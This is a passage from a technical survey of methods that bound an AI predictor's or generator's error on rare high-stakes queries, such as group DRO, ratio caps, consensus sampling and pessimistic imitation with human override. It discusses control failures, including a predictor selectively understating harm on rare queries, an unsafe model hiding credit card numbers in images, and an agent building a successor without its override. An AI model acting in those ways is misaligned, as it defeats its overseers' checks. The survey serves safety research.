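Averaging over the queries in a group removes most of this luck, but groups also differ in how predictable they are. Suppose one group of queries concerns hazards with a 50% chance and another concerns hazards with a 1% chance. The irreducible losses are 0.693 and 0.056 nats. A predictor that reports 50% for every query in the first group and 0.01% for every query in the second has losses of 0.693 and 0.092 nats. Group DRO on raw loss would put its weight on the first group, where the predictor cannot improve. The excess losses are zero and 0.036 nats, so group DRO on excess loss would put its weight on the second group.

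Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) encountered both problems in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They reported results as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. A model trained on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When only 10% of the training sentences came from reviews and the rest came from news, perplexity on new reviews rose to 43, which means the loss increased by 0.30 nats per word.

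Applying CVaR to individual sentences gave a perplexity above 80, because the sentences with the highest loss were mostly garbled text unlike anything in real use. Oren and colleagues instead sorted the sentences automatically into ten topics and applied CVaR to the topics. With raw loss, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews. They therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's irreducible loss, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it.

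Only the differences between topics determine which topic is worst, so the estimates can all be wrong by the same amount without affecting the result. Estimating these differences is easier than estimating the floor itself, though a simple model may be further from the floor on some topics than on others.

With these changes, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Training became unstable when α was small, so Oren and colleagues never used a value below 0.2, which lets a topic's weight rise at most fivefold.

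Part of the gain came from changing the target, as in the hazard example. A language model generates a sentence without being given its topic, so giving reviews more weight in training raises the probability it assigns to reviews. Suppose that reviews and news share no sentences and that the model has learned both kinds perfectly. If it assigns reviews a total probability of 10%, its divergence from the distribution of reviews is ln 10, or 2.30 nats per sentence, and its divergence from news is 0.11. If it assigns each kind 50%, both divergences are 0.69. This trade-off disappears when the query identifies its group, as a guardrail's question about harm usually would.

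### Choosing the mixture of training data

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) apply group DRO to the domains, or kinds of text, in a language model's training data. They first train a 280-million-parameter reference model in the ordinary way, then train a second model of the same size with group DRO. In this second step, a domain's loss is the second model's loss minus the reference model's, computed for each token and set to zero where it's negative. They average the domain weights over the whole run and use the averages as the domain proportions in the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the two small models takes 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

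On the Pile, a dataset with 22 domains, this raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model still had a lower loss on all 22 domains than one trained on the default mixture. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and noisiest domains need few examples, and that examples from the domains in between also improve the model on the others.

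The weights were not stable, however. When they used small models with a billion parameters, another collection of web pages gained the most weight.

The reference model is also a poor substitute for the floor if the concern is a hidden error. If the reference model and the second model both estimate a 1% hazard at 0.01%, the measured excess is zero and the domain gains no weight. Xie and colleagues wanted to use training data efficiently, and a reference model that shares the second model's weaknesses may do no harm for that purpose.

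### Robustness to later training

Recent work applies the same mathematics to a language model's later changes. Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests and then tune it for another task, which can weaken the refusals. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, maximize the lowest average reward over all models within a limited KL divergence of the one in training. For a given prompt, this amounts to maximizing

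−λ · ln E[e^(−reward/λ)]

with a further penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. A small λ puts more emphasis on the worst answers. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and a model earns a reward of 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Its score is 0.75, while a model that always earns 0.9 scores 0.9, although their average rewards are equal.

After being tuned on other tasks, models trained this way kept more of their safety behavior than models trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. In a separate test, models trained on mathematics and then tuned to write code kept 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark.

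The theory doesn't account for changes as large as the ones observed. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that most ordinary tuning stayed within 0.3 nats per token. Over a 100-token answer that is 30 nats, enough to raise an answer's probability from one in ten trillion to one, so no useful reward could be guaranteed for every model within that distance. Sabbaghi and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune instead of deriving it from the divergence. The objective also averages over prompts, so it does little for a rare kind of prompt on which the model is consistently bad.

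### Where the protection stops

Developers must identify a group before they can weight it. To meet Requirement 5.17 in full, they would have to find every query whose released answer could change the probability of the harm, which means predicting the consequences of answers before they have a predictor they trust. Any query they overlook keeps its natural weight. CVaR needs no group labels, but it doesn't protect groups smaller than α. For one-in-a-million groups, an estimate from a million sampled queries is based on a single query.

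Error can also concentrate within a group. With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the high-stakes queries have a mean excess loss of at most 0.01 nats. Reporting 1% for a harm whose true probability is 99% adds 4.5 nats of excess loss, so the predictor could do this on about one in 450 high-stakes queries and match the target on the others. Splitting the set into smaller groups and training for the worst of them tightens the limit, but each group then has fewer examples.

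Models generalize poorly on small groups even when training gives those groups priority. In the Waterbirds experiment with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than on training images, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to the loss of each group of n examples, with a constant C that they tuned. This raised the worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, it improved accuracy on the small groups but reduced it on the large ones.

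High-stakes queries may be much rarer than water birds on land. Suppose a billion training queries include 1,000 about a particular harm. To give them a tenth of the total weight, a developer has to count each one about 111,000 times as heavily as an ordinary query. A large network could reach a low weighted training loss by memorizing the 1,000 answers, but the ε/τ limit concerns the expected excess on new queries, which could still be high. Setting aside 100 of the queries for testing would reveal a common error. But if the predictor were badly wrong on one such query in 450, the test set would contain no example of the error about 80% of the time.

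## Methods that bound the error on every query

Reweighting lowers the average error on a chosen group, but a predictor can still be badly wrong on a few queries in that group. Other methods limit the error on each query. Data alone can't support such a limit for every possible distribution, as an earlier section explained, so these methods also need something else, usually a model or a person the developer already trusts.

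### Capping the probability ratio

Suppose that P is a trusted model and Q is the system people actually use. A ratio cap requires that, for every query x and every answer y,

Q(y | x) ≤ e^k · P(y | x)

Adding up both sides over the answers in an event shows that the event is at most e^k times as likely under Q as under P. With k = 2 the factor is 7.39, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under P has a chance below 7.4 in a billion under Q. The bound holds however rare the query is.

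A cap on the log ratio between Q and P limits its largest value, while KL divergence measures its average. A limit of 2 nats on KL(Q‖P) would let Q raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 11%.

The cap, Q ≤ e^k · P, limits only how far Q's probabilities can rise above P's. It keeps Q from producing unwanted answers too often, which is what a developer wants from a system that writes text, but it doesn't keep a guardrail from understating a risk. If P gives a harm a probability of 1%, Q can report zero, because the probability of "no harm" then rises only from 99% to 100%. With k = 2, the reversed cap, P ≤ e^k · Q, would force Q to report at least 0.135%. But a developer who had a trusted risk estimate for every query could use that estimate directly.

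### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a ratio cap to keep models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. For each work, the trusted model is one trained without that work. A model is near access-free if no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under any of these trusted models, with k in bits. A model that has never seen a novel will almost never write out a page of it by chance, so if k is small, the capped model will almost never do so either.

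Training a separate model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two halves, so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. For any given work, at least one of the models, q₁ or q₂, has never seen it. They combine the two as

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z

where Z is the sum of the minimums over all answers, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂. The combined model gives any event at most 1/Z times the probability that either model gives it.

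Suppose each model recites a memorized text from its own half 50% of the time and otherwise writes ordinary text from the same distribution as the other model. Each memorized text has probability zero under the other model, so the minimum of its two probabilities is zero. The combined model therefore writes only ordinary text, and the factor 1/Z is 2. If the total variation distance between the two models were 0.99, the factor would be 100.

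The minimum is hard to compute for whole texts, so Vyas and colleagues also give a rejection method. It draws an answer from any model, including one trained on all the data, and draws again if the answer's probability is more than 2^k times its probability under q₁ or q₂. If a fraction ν of answers passes, the final cap is k + log₂(1/ν) bits, and each answer takes 1/ν attempts on average. Rejecting half of all answers therefore adds one bit to the cap and doubles the average number of attempts.

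Vyas and colleagues tested this on a collection of small photographs to which they added many copies of two extra images, about 2% of the training data. The ordinary model often reproduced the two images. With k set to 500 bits, none of 2,000 samples reproduced them, and the method rejected only 3.5% of the ordinary model's output. Even a factor of 2^500 leaves copying very unlikely, because they estimate that a model without access would generate any particular image with a probability of about 2^−7,680. The estimate covers only exact copies.

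Vyas and colleagues also combined two 350-million-parameter language models, one token at a time. The loss fell from 3.2 to 3.16, and the cap per token averaged 7% of the next token's entropy. If every token were average, the probability of a copied passage would fall with its length much faster than the cap loosened. The researchers accept that this won't hold strictly in practice, and the cap for a particular prompt can be far above the average.

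The method needs at least two models, each trained on part of the data, and m + 1 models if a work can appear in up to m documents. It also allows whatever the trusted model would do, so a user who pastes a text into the prompt and asks for a copy will get one. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable word-for-word copying. The protection covers a single prompt written independently of the training data, but not a long series of prompts or a prompt derived from a work's uncopyrightable ideas. Caps multiply over a series, so if each of 20 prompts allows a factor of 2, the whole exchange can be about a million times as likely as under the trusted model.

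### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) applies a cap to chatbots that should discuss only one subject. The trusted model is a small "guide" trained only on text about that subject. The guide does not take the user's prompt as input, so no prompt can manipulate it.

The large model proposes an answer, and a filter accepts it if its probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the answer's length in tokens. After T rejections the system declines to answer. On each attempt, the chance of producing a particular answer and accepting it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's probability. Over T attempts, for every possible prompt,

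probability of answer y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer. Take a 20-token answer about tax fraud, a medical guide that gives its tokens an average probability of one in 1,000, and k = 5. With one attempt, the bound is (32/1,000)^20, or about 10^−30. For a medical answer whose tokens average one in 20, the formula gives more than 1, so the cap doesn't restrict it.

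In the medical test, the large model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The large model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. Emde and colleagues also scored it counting a question as correct only if the filter accepted the full answer. When they capped the probability of each off-topic answer in a test collection at 10^−5, the score fell to 66.7%, and with a cap of 10^−10 it fell to 47.7%.

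The cap applies to each unwanted answer separately. There may be far more than 10^10 off-topic answers, so a limit of 10^−10 on each doesn't ensure that their total probability is small, and Emde and colleagues say that the total is intractable to compute. The guide also isn't given the question, so it could accept "Once a year" as a reply to a question about how often to shower. It often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so dangerous medical advice could pass.

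### When some of the models may be unsafe

These methods assume that the developer knows which model to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, drop that assumption. Their method takes several models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. It then repeats these steps for up to R rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
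2. Look up the probability that every model gives this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all of them.

If no round accepts an answer, the system abstains. In any round, the chance of giving a particular answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average chance under those s models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that is never specified.

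Suppose two of three models are safe and each give a harmful answer a probability of one in a billion, while the third gives it 50%. A model picked at random would give the harmful answer about one time in six. Consensus sampling with ten rounds would give it at most once in 100 million times.

The drawback is that the method sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 0.5% after 50 rounds. Overlap shrinks quickly as texts get longer. The fair coin and the 52.2% coin from an earlier section overlap by only about 3% over 10,000 flips, which raises the bound on abstention after 50 rounds to about 49%. Kalai and colleagues consider low overlap between ordinary language models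 a central limitation, but they expect more overlap in constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

One test of consensus sampling used images from the image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a credit card number in each of its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and abstention fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them simple to reject.

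### The most cautious plausible imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's pessimistic imitator also takes a minimum, over plausible hypotheses about one trusted person. When the hypotheses are ranked by posterior weight, a hypothesis is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.

Suppose that the imitator handles email for someone who replies to messages, forwards them or deletes them, and that α is 5%.

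| Hypothesis | Weight | Weight needed | Reply | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3.0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 4.5% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 6% | 4.8% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 4% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Minimum over A, B and C | | | 50% | 20% | 0% |

D is not plausible. The minimums add up to 70%, so the imitator asks the person what to do the other 30% of the time.

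An earlier section showed that tuning a model under a KL limit is unsafe when the base model is an ordinary imitator. Here, the ordinary Bayesian mixture deletes messages 8.2% of the time, so a tuned policy could delete every message and stay within 2.5 nats of the mixture, even if A is the true hypothesis and the person never deletes anything. Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic minimum as the base instead. By their Theorem 4, if the true hypothesis is plausible, any policy within b nats of the minimum is also within b nats of the trusted person.

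The divergence KL(π‖base) is the average of ln(π/base) over actions drawn from π. The minimum is never larger than the true probability, so replacing the minimum with the truth can only lower each term. A policy that replies to 80% of messages and forwards 20% has a divergence of 0.38 nats from the minimum and 0.03 from A. A policy that ever deletes a message has an infinite divergence from both.

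Theorem 3 restates the earlier result that the chance that the truth, with prior weight w, will ever stop being plausible is at most α/w. That happens only if its posterior weight falls below α, which requires the data to be more than w/α times as probable under the whole mixture as under the truth. When the data come from the true source, the expected value of this ratio never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever exceeds w/α is at most α/w.

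Even with both theorems, a large limit still lets a policy often take actions that the trusted person rarely takes. The minimum rules out an action only if at least one plausible hypothesis rules it out.

A policy that always acts also uses up its allowance quickly. In the email example, it is at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, from the minimum at every decision, which adds up to 36 nats over 100 decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy ask for help instead of acting.

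If the imitator asks the person for help with probability θ, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the person in charge. The imitator takes the action itself with at most the person's probability, and the person, when asked, adds at most θ times that probability. If θ is 1% at every step, any event over 100 steps is at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be with the person in charge, but over 1,000 steps the bound grows to about 21,000 times. The protection over a long run therefore depends on how soon requests for help become rare.

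The earlier bound on requests is extremely loose. It limits only the expected sum of θ³ over all time, where θ is the probability of a request at each step, so requests must become less frequent but need not stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also derive a general limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would be rare if the person were acting, but this limit falls only with a power of the logarithm of the event's rarity. Under a fixed cap on the ratio of the imitator's probability to the person's, the limit would fall in proportion to the person's probability.

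Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic minimum for a large language model. Separately trained models might stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every plausible kind of behavior. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit what a very capable system achieves.

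### Golden Handcuffs

The *Golden Handcuffs* agent from an earlier section, whose prior allows a reward as low as −L, usually doesn't need to imitate anyone. Ebtekar and Cohen add an override that lets a trusted mentor, either a person or a safe policy, choose the action whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below.

The proof of Theorem 1 in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* uses hypotheses that behave normally until some event E. The agent's prior includes similar hypotheses, under which the reward is −L forever after E, and here they help the developer. Because the best possible reward is 1, the override triggers if a permanent reward of −L has a probability of at least 2/(L + 1). If L is a million, a probability of two in a million is enough.

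Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent's own policy never causes an event E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant. So if a catastrophe has a short description and the mentors would never cause it, the agent won't either.

The expected number of overrides is at most L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ), where w is now the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, which doubles this limit. If K(E) + C is 30, w is 2^−100 and γ is 0.99, the limit is about 7 trillion overrides, though the actual number could be far smaller.

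The agent also hands control to mentors at random, to learn strategies it would not try itself. With γ at 0.99, the published schedule gives mentors about 70% of the steps around step one million and 4% around step one trillion. Learning from mentors lets the agent eventually match or exceed its best mentor's performance at almost every step.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent can't be computed, and that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. It may never achieve things that are beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the override, and a mentor could be unable to prevent this.

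### Correcting a program with its own answers

For some mathematical functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the right answer on any input, without a trusted model or abstention. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced this technique, called self-correction, in 1990.

The simplest case is a linear function on the whole numbers modulo a prime, which satisfies

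f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

Suppose that a program computes a linear function f correctly on all but a share δ of inputs. We can find f(x) by picking r uniformly at random, running the program on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Each input is uniformly random on its own, so each answer is wrong with probability at most δ, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ for every x.

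For example, let f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and suppose the program wrongly returns 0 for x = 5. With r = 40, it returns 12 for 5 + 40 = 45 and 78 for 40. Subtracting gives 12 − 78 = −66, which is 35 modulo 101, the correct value of f(5).

Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the error further. If δ is 1%, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority of 11 attempts is wrong less than once in 30 million. This takes 22 runs of the program instead of one. A similar method works for multiplication, because a product can be split into four products of random numbers.

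Self-correction would also defeat selective deviation. A program built to give a false answer for x = 5 would receive only 45 and 40, and neither number alone carries information about x.

There is no known counterpart to adding r for questions in natural language. To correct a guardrail's answer about whether a chatbot's reply will lead a user to harm, a developer would need to turn that question into randomly chosen ordinary questions whose answers together determine the original one. Paraphrases don't do this because they all concern the same dangerous reply. A predictor that is wrong about a one-in-a-million kind of question can be wrong about every paraphrase, whereas in the linear case two random inputs would both avoid an equally small set of errors 99.9998% of the time. The related questions in the consistency checks described earlier also concern the same reply, so a predictor can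 answer them consistently but wrongly.
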